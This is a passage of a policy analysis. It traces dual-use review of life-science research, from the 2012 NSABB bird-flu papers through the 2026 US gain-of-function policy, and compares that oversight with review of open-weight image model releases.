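The board's official explanation was that new information had changed the balance of risk and benefit. The majority concluded in NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) that the revised papers would not enable misuse in the near term, because the viruses did not appear to be both highly lethal and able to spread through the air. Members had also seen unpublished evidence that knowing the mutations could help officials watch for dangerous strains in the wild.

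Clearer writing also contributed. The researchers had revised their manuscripts to explain the benefits and safety measures more fully, and in Geneva they had made clear that the viruses did not necessarily kill the ferrets, which some people had not realised.

This explanation fits Kawaoka's paper better than Fouchier's. Kawaoka had used a less harmful hybrid virus, and even the six board members who opposed publishing Fouchier's paper considered Kawaoka's less dangerous. They thought Fouchier's paper could directly help someone misuse the research. One of them, the microbiologist David Relman, said he had seen no new data suggesting that Fouchier's viruses were less virulent than natural H5N1. The board's acting chair, Paul Keim, said that even the twelve members who voted for publication were uneasy about how dangerous the virus was.

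Some members probably backed full publication because there was no channel for sharing the details selectively. Collins told the board that export controls and other countries' freedom-of-information laws made it impossible to set up selective access quickly. Officials also worried that withholding the details would damage a 2011 agreement under which countries share flu samples and the benefits of studying them. The board could then recommend only full publication or none. Board member Ken Berns told Holtcamp that "they couldn't make redaction work" because no agency would take on the job. Keim and several other members said afterward that they would still have preferred controlled access.

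The vote was close enough that an option to share the details selectively could have changed the outcome. If four of the twelve members who voted for full publication had preferred that option, they and the six dissenters would have formed a majority of ten against full publication. The board didn't vote on it in March, so nobody can know the result. But in the document recommending publication, NSABB also urged the government to build a secure channel because it expected more research that should not circulate widely.

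*Biosecurity Board Recommends Publication of Mutant-Flu Studies*, by Butler and Ledford, quotes a more sceptical molecular biologist, Richard Ebright, who thought NIH should never have funded the work. Ebright considered the reversal a practical decision, since much of the information was already public and the rest would probably leak. His view is consistent with Berns's account, but it also casts doubt on whether a secure channel would have kept the details secret for long.

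Some members thought the second review was unfair. Michael Osterholm, a public-health researcher, complained in a letter to NIH that the presentations were one-sided in favour of publication. Relman said he had too little time to assess new data that no outside scientist had reviewed.

The board also had a conflict of interest. NIH had funded both experiments, and it managed the board and funded some members' research. Michael Imperiale, a virologist who supported publishing both papers, admitted that the risk of offending a funder had crossed his mind, though he said he followed his conscience. Anthony Fauci, who led the NIH institute that had funded the work, called the idea of retaliation "preposterous". There is no evidence that any member voted out of fear, but the arrangement made the board's independence easy to question. Ehrlich proposed replacing NSABB with a presidential commission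 that had its own staff and budget and limited the funding agency's part in discussions. A board that reviewed image models while relying on their developers for money would attract the same suspicion.

### Other disputed papers

NSABB's first case, in 2005, was much quicker. Government scientists had reconstructed the flu virus that killed an estimated 50 million people in 1918 and 1919. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Case Studies in Dual Use Biological Research*, *Science* had already consulted senior health officials when the US health secretary insisted at the last minute that NSABB examine the work. The board unanimously endorsed publication. Donald Kennedy, the journal's editor, said *Science* could and would have published the paper whatever the board decided.

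In *Unmasking the 1918 Influenza Virus*, Fauci and Gerberding (2005) argued that the decision was justified because the techniques were already available and the findings could help scientists recognise dangerous changes in bird flu. Both were among the officials *Science* had consulted, and Julie Gerberding led the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, so they were not outside judges of government research. Keim later said he wished the board had had more time, because the case raised many of the questions that came up again in 2011.

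The same year, the health department asked the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* not to publish a Stanford analysis of how terrorists could poison the US milk supply. The journal delayed the paper for four weeks, then published it "as originally accepted", according to McCook's *PNAS publishes bioterror paper, after all*. The researchers had meant to show how to protect the supply, and the journal argued that open research makes the public safer. A department spokesman still disagreed, warning in HealthDay's *Bioterrorists Could Poison Milk Supply With Botulism* that the department, not the academy, would have to deal with any consequences.

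Soon after the bird-flu dispute, the *Journal of Infectious Diseases* agreed to withhold the genetic sequence of what appeared to be a new botulinum toxin, which existing antitoxins did not neutralise. The researchers who found the toxin had asked to publish without the sequence, and the journal consulted US government agencies before agreeing. *A New Synthesis for Dual Use Research of Concern* reports that the journal thought it irresponsible to release the sequence before countermeasures existed. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* argues that the decision may still have increased the risk, because scientists trying to develop an antitoxin could have used the sequence, and secrecy can slow their work.

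Authors can get around a journal's refusal by submitting to another journal, as happened with horsepox, a relative of the smallpox virus. A University of Alberta team led by David Evans used private money to recreate the virus. Two leading journals had rejected the team's paper by August 2017, according to Defense One's *It's Getting Too Easy to Create Dangerous Viruses* (2017). *PLOS One* then sent it to a committee of editors and outside experts, who unanimously decided that the benefits, especially for vaccines, outweighed the risks. The journal published it in January 2018.

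Pandora Report's *The Synthesis of Horsepox Virus and the Failure of Dual-Use Research* (2018) calls the research "all risk and no reward", partly because the United States already had a safer smallpox vaccine. Evans replied in CIDRAP's *Step-by-step horsepox study stokes dual-use controversy* that everything the team had described was well known in the field. But he had also told WHO that the work showed someone could recreate smallpox. The committee's statement included little about how it had weighed these points, so outsiders could not check its reasoning. The research also fell outside US rules on dual-use work.

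The outcomes of these cases were:

| Paper | Who reviewed it | What they wanted | What appeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1918 flu, 2005 | NSABB | full publication | the full paper |
| Milk supply, 2005 | US health department | no publication | the full paper, four weeks late |
| Kawaoka's bird flu, 2012 | NSABB | no methods at first, then full publication | a revised full paper, after more than five months |
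| Fouchier's bird flu, 2012 | NSABB and the Dutch government | NSABB: no methods at first, then full publication | a revised full paper, later still |
| Botulinum toxin | the journal and US agencies | no genetic sequence | the paper without the sequence |
| Horsepox, 2018 | *PLOS One*'s committee | full publication | the full paper, after other journals refused it |

Reviewers had the most lasting effect on the botulinum paper, whose authors had proposed the restriction. The health department opposed publishing the milk paper outright but could only use persuasion, which delayed publication by four weeks.

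### Sharing sensitive data through a third party

In October 2025, *Science* published a paper using a kind of access system that did not exist in 2012. A team led by Microsoft had used AI to redesign known toxins on a computer, to test whether companies that make DNA to order would notice a dangerous request. The companies' screening software missed hundreds of the redesigned sequences. The team then worked with the software's developers on a fix, and each program afterward missed only a few percent, according to AIChE's *AI-Designed Proteins Expose Gaps in Biosecurity* (2025).

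The paper made the weakness public, but the most sensitive data, including the redesigned sequences, are available only to researchers who apply to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit acting as a neutral third party. Access rules are stricter for more sensitive data. Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project* says *Science* recognised the arrangement as a model for publishing sensitive research. One IBBIS staff member contributed to the project, so the organisation is not completely independent of it.

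Several of the problems from 2012 did not recur. The authors wanted the restriction and planned for it, so they did not have to accept cuts to a finished paper. An organisation was willing to run the system. Readers could understand the main finding and repair their software without seeing every sequence, whereas flu researchers had wanted the exact mutations to look for them in wild viruses.

The arrangement is good evidence that authors, a journal and a third party can agree on gated access to data, but it is too recent to show whether the data will stay secret. The restriction also has little effect on experts who could produce similar sequences themselves. Jacob Beal, who worked on the software fix, accepted this, arguing that there is no point in trying to keep out people who already have the ability.

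Other researchers want to make such systems routine. *A national framework for managing dual-use research of concern*, published in August 2026, recommends sharing high-risk data through secure platforms that record who uses them. Jaime Yassif of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American security organisation, supports matching the level of access to the level of risk but says it is still unclear how much biological data this approach should cover.

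### How often review changed a paper

Disputes like these are rare. Rappert collected figures from journals and from the Wellcome Trust, a British research funder:

| Organisation | Period | What it received | Flagged for security | Refused for security |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American Society for Microbiology | after the 2003 guidelines | 16,000 manuscripts | 3 | not stated |
| Nature Publishing Group | 2005–2008 | 74,000 biology submissions | 28 | 0 |
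| Wellcome Trust | to the end of 2006 | grant proposals | 3 | 0 |
| Wellcome Trust | 2009 to early 2014 | grant proposals | 2 | 0 |

Nature Publishing Group flagged about one submission in 2,600, and the microbiology journals about one in 5,300. The Wellcome Trust turned down both of the later proposals, but for scientific reasons.

These figures leave out some of what reviewers achieved. *Grand Challenges for Biosafety and Biosecurity* says that editors have several times persuaded authors to remove or change details. *Rapid Proliferation of Pandemic Research* (Musunuri, Sandbrink and colleagues, 2021) mentions a journal that rejected manuscripts on smallpox and anthrax over security concerns. Some scientists may also have dropped a risky project or left out a detail before submitting a paper, and no journal would have a record of that.

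A low rate of flagged projects suggests that review would place little burden on research. In one study that Holtcamp describes, researchers screened 3,444 progress reports on NIH-funded projects and found possible dual-use risks in 2.9% of them. In another, researchers flagged 1.6% of 734 laboratory registration documents as potentially more serious but, after a closer look, found none whose results someone could readily use to harm the public. Ebright concluded that oversight of so few projects could not halt science.

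The low rate is much weaker evidence about safety, because reviewers may have missed dangerous papers. Holtcamp also reports a survey in which only 7.7% of 155 life-science journals had a written policy on dual-use research. One editor had handled dual-use manuscripts without having heard the term. Nobody raised the alarm when the bird-flu experiments went through NIH's funding process. The rate could therefore be low either because the field produces little dangerous work or because reviewers do not recognise it.

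### The complaint that review came too late

Supporters and critics of the bird-flu decision agreed that the review should have started earlier. Relman said that nobody wanted to discuss such questions "at the eleventh hour and fifty-ninth minute". By the time NSABB received the manuscripts, researchers had finished the experiments and created the viruses. The information the board was trying to restrict had also begun to spread. Fouchier had presented the results at a conference in Malta, and Ebright said that many flu researchers had seen the papers.

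Late review was also hard on the authors. NIH had requested, approved and funded the research, and the government then asked the scientists to withhold the results. An earlier reviewer could have suggested a safer experiment or agreed on a publication plan before the scientists had spent years on the work. The board had recommended early checks in 2007, but scientists resisted new rules and the government did not act.

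Journals have since become a weaker checkpoint. Many biologists now post preprints, which are papers put online before journal review. Musunuri and colleagues warn that this removes one of the last chances to catch a dangerous detail, which nobody can withdraw once it is on a public server. A scientist who posts a preprint decides alone whether to release it, much as a developer does with a model's weights.

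On 29 March 2012, while NSABB was reconsidering the bird-flu papers, the US government issued a policy requiring its agencies to check certain research for dual-use risks when scientists applied for funding.

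## Why gain-of-function oversight moved from the paper to the funding decision

The US policy of 29 March 2012 moved the first check for misuse from the finished paper to the grant application. Over the next fourteen years the government paused one group of experiments, created a committee to review others and, in July 2026, banned federal funding for what it calls dangerous gain-of-function research. Gain-of-function research gives an organism a new or stronger property. U.S. Right to Know's *NIH gain-of-function regulations are vague and secretive, advisers say* gives a routine example, adapting a flu strain to grow well in eggs for a vaccine. The dispute is about a much smaller group of experiments that could make a pathogen better able to cause a pandemic.

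### What the experiments might teach and what an accident might cost

Viruses keep changing, which is why manufacturers revise flu vaccines every year. Supporters of gain-of-function research argue that if scientists knew which mutations would let a bird virus spread between people, officials could watch for them in the wild, and work on a vaccine could start before an outbreak. H5N1 bird flu worried supporters because its death rate among known cases was more than fifty times one estimate of the rate for Covid-19 in the United States, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* (2025), a briefing for US legislators. Some supporters also hope to find drugs that work against whole families of viruses.

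Critics share these aims but doubt that the experiments help achieve them. They argue that such work has not led to vaccines or drugs, and that universal vaccines, faster manufacturing and computer modelling could protect people without anyone creating a more dangerous virus. An accident could release a pathogen to which nobody is immune, and most of its victims would have had no say in the research. Some ethicists would therefore allow an experiment only if no safer method could benefit public health as much.

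Nobody has good figures for how likely a laboratory accident is. Reporting rules vary with the pathogen and the funder, and no single database collects the reports. Suppose an escaped virus would kill ten million people. A 1 in 10,000 chance of escape per laboratory per year would then mean an average of 1,000 deaths per laboratory per year, while a 1 in 10 million chance would mean an average of one. The benefit is just as hard to estimate, because it depends on whether the predicted mutations ever appear in nature.

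Both sides of the bird-flu dispute had wanted an earlier review. The risk of an accident strengthens the case for one, because removing details from a paper doesn't help contain a virus the lab already has. The government also has more power before the work starts, since it can attach conditions to a grant. But reviewers of a proposal have to guess at results that reviewers of a paper can read.

### The 2012 policy and the funding pause

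The 2012 policy applied to 15 pathogens and toxins and seven kinds of experiment. A project needed further review only if it used one of those agents in one of those kinds of experiment and its results could be directly misused. The funding agency and the scientists then agreed on a plan to reduce the risk, which could change the experiment or how they shared the results. A companion policy in 2014 gave universities and other research institutions much of the screening work. The fixed list made the rules fairly easy to apply, but it left out many pathogens, including the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS.

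In October 2014, after a series of safety failures at government laboratories, the White House paused funding for gain-of-function experiments on flu, SARS and MERS. None of the failures involved the bird-flu studies. The pause affected 18 projects and contracts, and officials later exempted seven of them, according to the Congressional Research Service.

During the pause, the government commissioned the consulting firm Gryphon Scientific to study the risks and benefits. The firm had too little data on laboratory accidents to calculate reliable probabilities, so it mostly compared altered pathogens with natural ones. NSABB drew on the study and concluded in May 2016 that only a small share of gain-of-function experiments were risky enough to need extra oversight.

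Some researchers had warned that no such study could settle the argument, because the data were poor and people differ in how much risk they accept. Others replied that many fields assess risks with incomplete data. Gryphon's work partly supports both sides, because it could not show whether the most dangerous experiments were worth doing, but its comparison of pathogens helped the board decide which experiments needed closer review.

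### The 2017 framework and its few reviews

The White House published guidance for a new review process in January 2017, and the Department of Health and Human Services put it into practice that December. NIH, which is part of the department, then lifted the pause. Under the new process, if NIH expected a proposed project to create, transfer or use an enhanced pathogen that could cause a pandemic, it sent the proposal to a committee in the department. The committee asked, among other things, whether a safer method could answer the same question, and then advised NIH on whether to fund the project.

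The committee reviewed only three projects in its first five years, partly because the framework covered only pathogens likely to be both highly contagious and highly lethal, and partly because the committee depended on the funder to send it cases. No other department set up its own process under the guidance.

Whether a project was reviewed depended on the definition, as a dispute over research in Wuhan shows. NIH had funded scientists who altered a bat coronavirus, and the altered virus could infect human cells. Critics thought both the 2014 pause and the 2017 framework covered the work. Defenders answered that the original virus could already infect human cells, so the scientists had not made it more transmissible. NIH decided that neither set of rules applied, so the committee did not review the project.

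The framework also did not cover research done without federal money. In 2022 Boston University said one of its own disputed studies fell outside the rules for this reason, according to Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Questions grow over rules governing risky pathogen research*. Critics quoted there also wanted officials to be more open about how they reached their decisions.

### NSABB's advice and the 2024 policy

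NSABB's draft of autumn 2022 proposed extending review to pathogens with a low death rate, as Zimmer and Mueller (2022) reported in the *New York Times*. The coronavirus behind Covid-19 is an obvious example, which kills a small share of the people it infects but spreads so easily that it has killed millions. The final advice, in early 2023, also recommended ending the blanket exemptions for vaccine development and disease surveillance.

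Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins University, thought the advice was "so vaguely written" that it might cover the kind of research that produced the Ebola vaccine. Gronvall told Zimmer and Mueller (2023) that the government lacked the technical capacity for so many reviews. Another expert wanted the White House to go further and create an independent agency. In testimony to a House committee that October, the biosecurity specialist Gerald Parker also urged Congress to commission an analysis of options for independent oversight (Parker, 2023).

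In May 2024 the White House combined its rules for dual-use research with those for enhanced pandemic pathogens. The new policy would have sent more studies to special review but was narrower than a 2023 proposal, according to University of Nebraska Medical Center's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024). Research on extinct pathogens would have faced the closest scrutiny. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who had long campaigned for stricter rules, gave the policy an A minus in an interview with Zimmer and Mueller (2024). He found it much clearer than the old guidance but regretted that the public would not get detailed information about the risky projects.

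The policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which directed the White House science office to revise or replace the policy within 120 days. The order also directed agencies to suspend federally funded work that might be dangerous gain-of-function research. Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health reported that Lipsitch cautiously welcomed the order, while other experts found its wording vague and too broad. The replacement was due in early September 2025 but came more than ten months late. Until then, it was unclear which older rules still applied.

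### What the 2026 policy prohibits

The U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) is dated 20 July 2026, and officials released it eight days later. It replaces the policies of 2012, 2014, 2017 and 2024. It has no fixed list of pathogens, and research counts as dangerous gain-of-function if it meets two conditions. The first is that the work seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving at least one of seven outcomes:

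1. making a biological agent more harmful, which includes creating "mirror" organisms built from mirror-image versions of life's molecules
2. weakening useful immunity to the agent, or a vaccine against it
3. making the agent resistant to useful drugs or other treatments, or harder to detect
4. making it more stable, more transmissible or easier to disseminate
5. changing which species or tissues it can infect
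6. making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it
7. creating or recreating an eradicated or extinct agent

The second condition is that the research could have "significant negative societal consequences", such as serious damage to public health, farming, the economy, national security or the environment. The harm may come from dangerous information as well as from an escaped organism.

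Most of the list is more than twenty years old. The first five outcomes cover six of the seven kinds of experiment in the Fink report of 2004, whose authors wanted scientists to have such work reviewed. The 2026 policy denies it federal money altogether. The funding rules are:

| Type of research | Federal funding |
|---|---|
| Dangerous gain-of-function | prohibited |
| Potential dangerous gain-of-function | allowed only after outside review |
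| Work in a country of concern, or abroad by a person or institution of concern | prohibited |
| Other risky research abroad | allowed only after an assessment of the threat and the local oversight |

### How a proposal moves through review

Before applying for federal money, the lead scientist must declare in writing whether the project is, or might be, dangerous gain-of-function research. If it might be, the scientist works on a first analysis of risks and benefits with an institutional review entity, a committee of at least five experts with no stake in the project. An official at the institution also certifies that the application is accurate.

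If an agency is interested in funding the project, the scientist and the committee prepare a full assessment and a plan for reducing the risks. The plan can change the experiment, tighten computer security or require the scientists to alert a journal before they submit a paper. A limit on what the team may publish can therefore become a condition of the grant years before the team writes a manuscript.

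The file then goes to the independent third-party review body (ITPRB), a single board for the whole government. Its members must have expertise in fields ranging from microbiology and clinical medicine to ethics and law enforcement. They have 90 days to make a recommendation, "to the extent practicable", or 30 days in a public-health emergency or a case critical to national security. The board must publish its members' names and an annual report on its recommendations.

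The funding agency still makes the final decision. NIH's director, Jay Bhattacharya, wrote in the *Wall Street Journal* that agencies would no longer mark their own homework, according to Reardon's article in *Science*. This is a real change from the 2017 framework. The board is independent of the office that wants to fund a project, but not of the government, since the agencies set it up and officials can sit on it.

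After an award, the institution's committee checks the project at least once a year. If the work turns out to be dangerous gain-of-function research, the scientist must stop at once and notify the institution and the agency within 24 hours.

The system depends heavily on honest declarations. Each year, the ITPRB may audit up to 25% of negative declarations, in which a scientist reports no such risk, but there is no minimum. Even if it audited the full 25%, a false declaration would have a three-in-four chance of going unaudited that year.

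Severe penalties partly make up for this. A scientist or institution that breaks the rules can lose current federal funding and be barred from new life-science funding for up to five years. The policy also makes compliance a condition of payment under the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover three times its losses from people who defraud it. Scientists can lose their funding even for failing to recognise that an experiment has unexpectedly become dangerous.

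### What the policy leaves out

The ban applies only to federal money. An institution that receives it must also screen its privately funded research and report any dangerous or potentially dangerous work each year, but the policy does not forbid that work. Institutions without federal funding are only "strongly encouraged" to set up similar checks. This is a large gap, since Gryphon estimated in 2023 that a quarter of American research on human pathogens takes place in the private sector. The government acknowledges that stopping all such work would require a new law.

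The policy does not prohibit purely computational research unless it involves a foreign country, institution or person of concern. A team may design a new pathogen on a computer, but the policy applies once a proposal includes plans to make it. This distinction makes sense for accidents, because a computer file cannot infect anyone, but less sense for misuse, since someone else could make what the file describes. The White House will convene a group to monitor work that combines biology and artificial intelligence.

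The policy gives journals no new duties. It suggests that they consider setting up review procedures, and that editors "could consider" examining a risky manuscript more strictly than usual. A privately funded scientist could therefore carry out a prohibited kind of experiment and publish it without federal review, unless the journal chose to arrange one.

### Objections and the government's answer

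Even people who wanted stricter rules are unsure what this policy will do. In *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (Reardon, 2026), Lipsitch, now at Stanford, said the ways agencies might apply it "range from too permissive to too restrictive". Gronvall was harsher and thought the government intended "to put a chill on all kinds of research" on infectious disease.

The policy's wording supports the complaint about vagueness. The policy bans research with a "substantial risk" of one of the seven outcomes, while research that "could potentially" lead to one can go to the ITPRB. It defines a potential outcome as one that experts would expect with "a non-trivial likelihood", but it does not define a substantial risk. A scientist who puts the chance of such an outcome at 10% cannot tell from the text whether to apply for a review or drop the idea. The definition of a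 risk-reduction plan adds to the confusion because it rules out using the plan to permit potential dangerous gain-of-function research, even though the policy requires a plan for that research.

Reardon also reports Gronvall's point that scientists often cannot predict an experiment's result, which is why they do the experiment. A scientist who wrongly declares a project safe may lose five years of funding, and one who declares a possible danger faces more paperwork, a delay and perhaps a ban. Scientists therefore have a reason to avoid borderline work, and no annual report would record their decision to study something else.

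The projects that NIH suspended under the 2025 order are the best evidence so far that broad definitions affect work with little pandemic risk. Forty were still on hold in July 2026, and about half involved tuberculosis. Scientists do not usually expect tuberculosis to cause a dangerous outbreak, because it spreads slowly and antibiotics can treat it, but this reasoning is weaker for an experiment that would make the bacterium resistant to antibiotics. Some of the other suspended projects seem less dangerous, because they studied antibodies against deadly viruses without using the viruses directly. But NIH chose all these projects before the new policy existed, so the suspensions do not show how the ITPRB would judge them.

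The American Society for Microbiology argues that shutting down the research categories in the policy "will impede our ability as a nation to address infectious disease threats". Its chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, told CIDRAP that the government should invest in safer facilities and training instead of risking a ban on useful research (*Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*). Better facilities would reduce accidents but would not stop someone from misusing published results.

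Brenna Doran, an infection-control consultant, asked in Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026) what gap another oversight committee would fill. The record since 2017 suggests the gap is projects that funders didn't refer for review, since the earlier committee saw only what funders sent it. The new board can check declarations that funders and scientists have accepted as safe. This supports having the board but doesn't justify the breadth of the ban.

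The government replies that the policy replaces several complicated and subjective sets of rules with "a single, clear standard". ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a page from the health department's emergency-preparedness office, says the policy is not intended to impede basic or applied research, or its publication. The policy also states that it does not prohibit the development of essential medical products. But the standard isn't yet clear. If a vaccine project required one of the seven outcomes, reviewers would have to weigh its benefit against the possible harm, and the policy doesn't explain how.

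Guidance from the funding agencies could settle many of these questions. Counting from the policy's date, the agencies had until 18 October 2026 to establish the ITPRB and until 17 November to issue guidance to institutions. Both deadlines fall eight days later if counted from the policy's public release. Neither the guidance nor a list of the board's members appears to have been public by early December, although officials may have made unannounced progress. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a notice to grant holders, keeps the suspended projects on hold until both the guidance and the board are in place.

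## Where the comparison with life-science research holds and where it fails

American officials now review some pathogen research before it begins, after years of seeing finished papers too late. Open-weight image models raise a similar problem. Nobody can recall published weights or a published paper, and the people who decide to publish rarely suffer the harm. But the two cases differ in ways that affect what a reviewer could achieve:

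| Point of comparison | Paper on a dangerous pathogen | Open-weight image model |
|---|---|---|
| What becomes public | a description of methods and results | a working tool |
| What a misuser still needs | a laboratory, materials and training | a home computer, or only an app someone else has built |
| Harm | rare, but possibly millions of deaths | frequent, usually to one person or a few at a time |
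| Evidence of misuse | mostly forecasts | abuse observed since 2022 |
| Who can say no | the funder before the work, the journal after it | the developer |
| Number of releasers | many laboratories and journals | few developers of base models, many makers of adapters |
| Help to defenders | can guide surveillance and vaccines | helps people build detectors, but does little for the person depicted |

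### A description and a working tool

A biologist who reads how to make a virus spread more easily still needs a laboratory and a lot of practice to make it, whereas someone who downloads an image model can start using it the same day. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) argue that publication most helps people who are capable enough to use a piece of knowledge but not to discover it. For a pathogen paper, these are mainly trained biologists, but for published weights they include almost everyone who owns a suitable computer, since few of them could afford to train the model themselves.

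*Reducing malicious use of synthetic media research* (Ovadya and Whittlestone, 2019) also emphasizes how much skill a misuser still needs, and it distinguishes three kinds of hazard. An "attention hazard" alerts people to a harmful possibility, a "data hazard" gives people with some skill the details they need, and a "product hazard" is software ready to use for harm. The bird-flu papers were attention and data hazards. The paper lists trained models among the data hazards, so an image model, when it is first released, is closer to a pathogen paper than it first appears.

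But turning weights into a product takes far less work than turning a paper into a virus. According to Kamachee and colleagues, people who misused Stable Diffusion at first mostly made pictures of celebrities. Once developers added tools such as DreamBooth, abusers could target almost anyone who had a few photographs online.

Ovadya and Whittlestone call this kind of progression an "access ratchet", because people can rarely undo a step that makes misuse easier. They also describe Face2Face, a technique for changing a person's expressions in a video, which had not progressed this way. Its developers kept their code private, and three years later nobody had built an easy-to-use product based on the technique. Secrecy may not have been the reason, since engineers with the right skills were in demand elsewhere. Still, the case suggests that withholding code can slow misuse if no easy tool exists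 yet. A reviewer should therefore ask how much work remains before a beginner could misuse a model, even if nobody has misused it yet.

### Whether publication helps defenders

Shevlane and Dafoe mainly ask whether publication helps attackers more than defenders. A software company that learns of a flaw can often write a fix within weeks and send it to users automatically, so disclosing flaws usually improves security. Disclosing how to make a biological virus is riskier because some viruses, such as HIV, have no vaccine. Misuse of AI can also be hard to defend against, because it often exploits social habits that people cannot easily give up, such as trusting a familiar voice. In one case Shevlane and Dafoe describe, criminals faked the voice of a company's chief executive on the telephone.

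Intimate images fit this pattern closely. Abusers exploit the fact that people appear in photographs, which no software update can change. Open models do help researchers build detectors, but a picture that everyone knows is fake can still humiliate the person in it. Detectors can also help attackers. In tests of Grover, a 2019 model that wrote fake news, articles that had got past its detector were harder to detect afterward, unless the detector trained on many of them.

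Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will be bad for security "in a significant fraction of cases". They deliberately leave out benefits other than security, such as scientific progress, so their conclusion supports caution but is not enough to decide whether to release a model.

Shevlane and Dafoe also reject the excuse that somebody else would soon publish the same thing. Researchers should instead ask, "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" This conflicts with marginal-risk tests, such as Black Forest Labs' comparison of FLUX.2 with its rivals. A developer who follows their advice may hold back a fairly safe model while rivals release less safe ones. A reviewer who covered every developer could make a decision for the whole field, so the argument supports a common rule better than restraint by one company.

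Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, analyses mathematically who would get the same ability anyway. Release increases a group's expected capability after *t* years by

ΔC = q e^(−λt)

Here *q* is how useful the model is to the group, and *λ* is the rate at which its members would find a substitute if the developer kept the model private. If organised offenders would need six months on average, *λ* is 2 per year. After one year, release gives them 14% of *q*, because most would have found a substitute by then. If casual abusers would need ten years on average, *λ* is 0.1 and they gain 90%. Withholding the model therefore mainly delays casual abusers, and safeguards that experts can remove may still be worthwhile if they deter beginners.

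Commey's evidence comes mostly from cybersecurity, where defenders may need the model as much as attackers do. Victims of fake intimate images gain nothing from having the model, which strengthens the case for withholding one with a new ability. Withholding another ordinary generator achieves little, because casual abusers already have substitutes and so their *λ* is high.

### Rare catastrophe and common injury

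Grinbaum and Adomaitis (2023), in *Dual Use Concerns of Generative AI and Large Language Models*, want to apply the rules for dual-use research of concern to generative AI because the barriers to misuse are low and the possible harm is large. They think it would be strange to hold a manufacturer responsible when someone is hurt with a kitchen knife, and they suggest that the rules could cover only technologies with a demonstrable potential for large-scale harm.

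Image models meet this test because many separate harms add up. Kamachee and colleagues cite a finding by the research firm Graphika that 34 providers of synthetic intimate images drew over 24 million visitors in September 2023. The scale is clearly large, although some visitors may never have made an image and the figure does not show which models the providers used.

Grinbaum and Adomaitis also rewrite NSABB's seven categories of dangerous experiment for AI, and here the comparison is strained. NSABB's category for changing which hosts a pathogen can infect becomes a concern that cheap models increase the number of people who can misuse them, which is reasonable but has little to do with the original category. A reviewer of image models would do better to ask directly whether a model can undress a photographed adult, or how much retraining it would need to do so.

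The difference in harm also changes what counts as success. If a single paper could help cause a pandemic, a board that stopped nine out of ten dangerous papers might still fail disastrously. A board reviewing image models would spare many people if its safeguards prevented even a third of the abuse from new models.

Reviewers can also learn more when harm is frequent. Grinbaum and Adomaitis say NSABB's recommendations had no lasting impact on science, partly because NSABB asked scientists to consider scenarios that were "highly unlikely but still credible". Reviewers of image models can start with abuse that has already happened. A year after a release, they can check whether offenders adopted the model and revise their tests.

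However, the risk of a rare catastrophe can justify more burdensome precautions. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) calls for independent evaluation before developers release weights, but only for models they suspect could help create weapons of mass destruction. A 90-day delay is easier to defend when a mistake could kill millions than when a model adds only a little to existing abuse.

### Who can say no

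Biology's reviewers get most of their power from public funding, and on this point the comparison with AI fails almost completely. A university that ignores the American biology policy can lose its federal grants. Grinbaum and Adomaitis acknowledge that this threat would not work for AI, because private companies pay for most generative models. They warn that any framework may lack "teeth", since the technology is cheap to reproduce and developers work in many countries.

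Capable base image models are easier to review than life-science papers in that there are fewer of them. Journal editors had to pick out a few worrying papers from thousands of harmless ones, whereas reviewers could examine each base model closely. But reviewers who looked only at base models would miss what Ovadya and Whittlestone call the "composition problem", in which two harmless pieces of work, such as an image editor and an adapter for one person's face, become dangerous when combined.

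Having few developers also worsens the "defector problem". If five companies filter their training data and a sixth does not, abusers can all use the sixth company's model.

### Redaction, staged release and other verdicts

A review can end in more than approval or refusal, and most decisions about a paper have a counterpart for a model:

| Verdict on a paper | Verdict on a model | How they differ |
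|---|---|---|
| Publish in full | Release | the model is ready to use |
| Redact the methods | Release after changes | an editor can cut text in a day, but removing an ability may require new training |
| Share with vetted readers | Gated release | recipients get a tool they can copy |
| Delay | Staged release | the developer can learn from a hosted version in the meantime |
| Withhold | Hold the weights | people can still use the model as a service |

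The last row describes an advantage for image models. A developer can keep the weights private and still let people make pictures, a middle option that NSABB lacked for the bird-flu papers. Users would lose only the benefits that depend on having the weights.

A "redacted" model would never have learned from sexual pictures. Adding a filter or using ordinary unlearning would not be enough. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls data filtering the safeguard that is currently "hardest to strip out after release". Similarly, in biosecurity, *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (2026) proposes sorting new biological data into risk tiers and restricting the small part that could give AI models dangerous abilities.

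Redaction is less of a loss to an image model's users than it would have been to readers of the bird-flu papers. Health officials wanted the exact mutations that the board had proposed to remove, while most people who edit photographs do not need to generate nudity. But redaction may be easier to reverse in a model. A reader of a redacted paper has to work out the missing methods and then carry out the experiment, while a user can restore a model's ability to generate nudity by fine-tuning it on pictures from the web.

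Sharing only with vetted people works better for data than for weights. Suppose a developer gives the weights to 500 approved users, and each has a 0.5% chance of leaking them within a year. The chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.995⁵⁰⁰, or about 92%. Some recent proposals therefore let approved users work with a model without receiving its files. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) suggests that trusted institutions could use sensitive AI systems for science through monitored cloud services, with identity checks and detailed records. *ABC-Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents' biological skills, supports leaving some dangerous abilities out of widely available models while keeping them available to accredited researchers. Both approaches, like other forms of gated access, are better suited to laboratories than to artists working at home.

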